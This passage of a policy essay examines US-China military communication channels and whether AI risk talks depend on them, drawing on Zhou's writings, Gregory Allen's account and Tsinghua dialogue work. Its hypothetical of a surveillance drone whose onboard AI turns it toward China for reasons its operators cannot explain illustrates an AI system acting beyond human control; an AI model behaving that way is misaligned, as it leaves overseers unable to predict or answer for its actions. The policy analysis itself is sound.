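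These conversations were planned, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone would answer in an emergency. Zhou's question about third parties is also unresolved. If a Chinese coastguard ship sank a Philippine vessel, the American commander would have a treaty ally to consider but couldn't speak for Manila, and Beijing might refuse to discuss the matter with Washington.

It is also unclear who will represent China in these channels. The Star reported in *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) that in November 2026, during an anti-corruption purge, observers had to identify new theatre commanders from their insignia and the seating at a meeting in Beijing. An acquaintance made at a conference is less useful if one of the officers may soon be gone. More meetings may still follow. Asked about a possible visit by Hegseth and Paparo, the Chinese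 defence ministry's spokesperson spoke of continuing coordination on dialogues but did not confirm the trip.

### An illustration: the aircraft that turns the wrong way

A hypothetical case illustrates what a call between commanders could achieve. An American surveillance drone is flying sixty nautical miles off the Chinese coast when it suddenly turns towards land. A Chinese fighter is already nearby, and the theatre commander has a few minutes to decide whether to have the drone shot down.

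Suppose first that the aircraft has lost its radio link and is following a preprogrammed emergency route. The American commander calls, explains this, and says the aircraft will turn back out to sea in three minutes. Chinese radar operators watch it do so. The call works because the American knows what the aircraft will do next and the Chinese can check the prediction without trusting anyone.

Now suppose that onboard AI software chooses the aircraft's route from sensor data, and nobody on the American side knows why it turned. The American commander can truthfully say that no one ordered the turn, but a commander who had ordered it would say the same. The American also can't predict where the aircraft will go next. The call couldn't establish what had happened, but it might still prevent something worse, for example if the American made clear that shooting down an uncrewed aircraft would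 not bring retaliation.

Military-to-military channels only work if both sides answer. In February 2023, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China said wind had blown it off course, but the Americans considered it a spy balloon and shot it down. US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin then asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, who refused the call. Regular military talks were still suspended at the time.

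Zhou's other ideas don't fit this case well. He wants pilots and sailors to talk to each other directly, but this aircraft has no pilot aboard, and a remote operator who has lost the link may have little useful to say. He also asked in the interview why the United States needs to watch China so intensively with ships and aircraft when it has drones and satellites. If Washington sent more drones instead, fewer crews would be at risk, but there would be more incidents of this kind.

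It might help a little if each side told the other in advance how its uncrewed aircraft normally behave when they lose contact. The maritime safety talks would be a natural place to do this. Armed forces might object that a predictable aircraft is easier to capture, and advance notice wouldn't help much with software whose behaviour its own operators can't predict.

### Do AI talks depend on the military channels?

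Zhou has never explicitly linked military-to-military channels to reducing AI risk. His 2021 article lists AI among the fields that need confidence-building measures. The summary of his 2024 interview by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy mentions limits on military AI and the importance of bilateral military talks in the same sentence, but in the interview he discussed them in answers to separate questions. He did not mention AI when he discussed the theatre commanders' line.

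*Trust but Talk* is Zhou's most explicit statement, but it only lists the military contacts and the AI measures in the same table, without saying that one must come before the other. He does give a new reason why nuclear talks would be hard. To discuss human oversight of AI in nuclear command and control, each government would first have to explain what its system looks like, which he says "won't happen in the foreseeable future". In practice, this may be a bigger obstacle than the difference in arsenals, because secrecy would remain a problem even if the arsenals were equal. Oddly, he still presents human oversight as a principle for the two governments to agree on and doesn't mention the Lima statement, which was then eight months old.

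The idea that AI talks depend on military contact is an inference from Zhou's wider writing. It is reasonable if it means that officers who already know each other will find it easier to discuss a difficult subject. But contact hasn't been enough in the past. Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in 2022 that the Defense Department had twice asked to discuss AI risks with the Chinese military during his time there, and that the Chinese refused both times to allow the topic on the agenda.

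Allen published this account before Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so the break in contact that followed the visit can't explain the PLA's refusals. Zhou's article urging the two countries to deal with military AI, "the sooner the better", had appeared the year before, but the PLA evidently didn't share his urgency. Allen's account is American and doesn't give the Chinese side's reasons. The PLA may have feared revealing how far behind it was, or suspected that the Americans mainly wanted information.

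Two of Zhou's colleagues at Tsinghua, Xiao and Zhu (2024), would start with the wider governance of AI. In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, published the day before his interview, they argued that the governments would find it easier to agree on this than on military security, because trust is low and the same technology has civilian and military uses. They thought official talks on military AI were unlikely in the near term, partly because of the American election.

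Xiao and Zhu drew on their centre's Track II dialogue with Brookings. The experts there had few real cases of military AI to study, so they invented scenarios, such as commanders using large models to support battlefield decisions. A working group agreed on the meaning of 25 terms but could not settle the difference between "autonomy" and "intelligence". Officers at a first official meeting would probably do no better than these specialists, who met twice a year. Xiao and Zhu therefore wanted the unofficial talks to keep addressing military questions, and noted that the organisers sent summary reports to their governments.

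The disagreement with Zhou is fairly small, since he also expected military AI talks only in the long term. The official talks have so far followed the course that Xiao and Zhu recommended. But starting with civilian talks leaves a practical gap. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 came out of talks led by a treasury secretary and a vice-premier, while military commanders have their own line. It isn't clear which of the two should be used if, for example, an uncrewed aircraft turned towards the Chinese coast.
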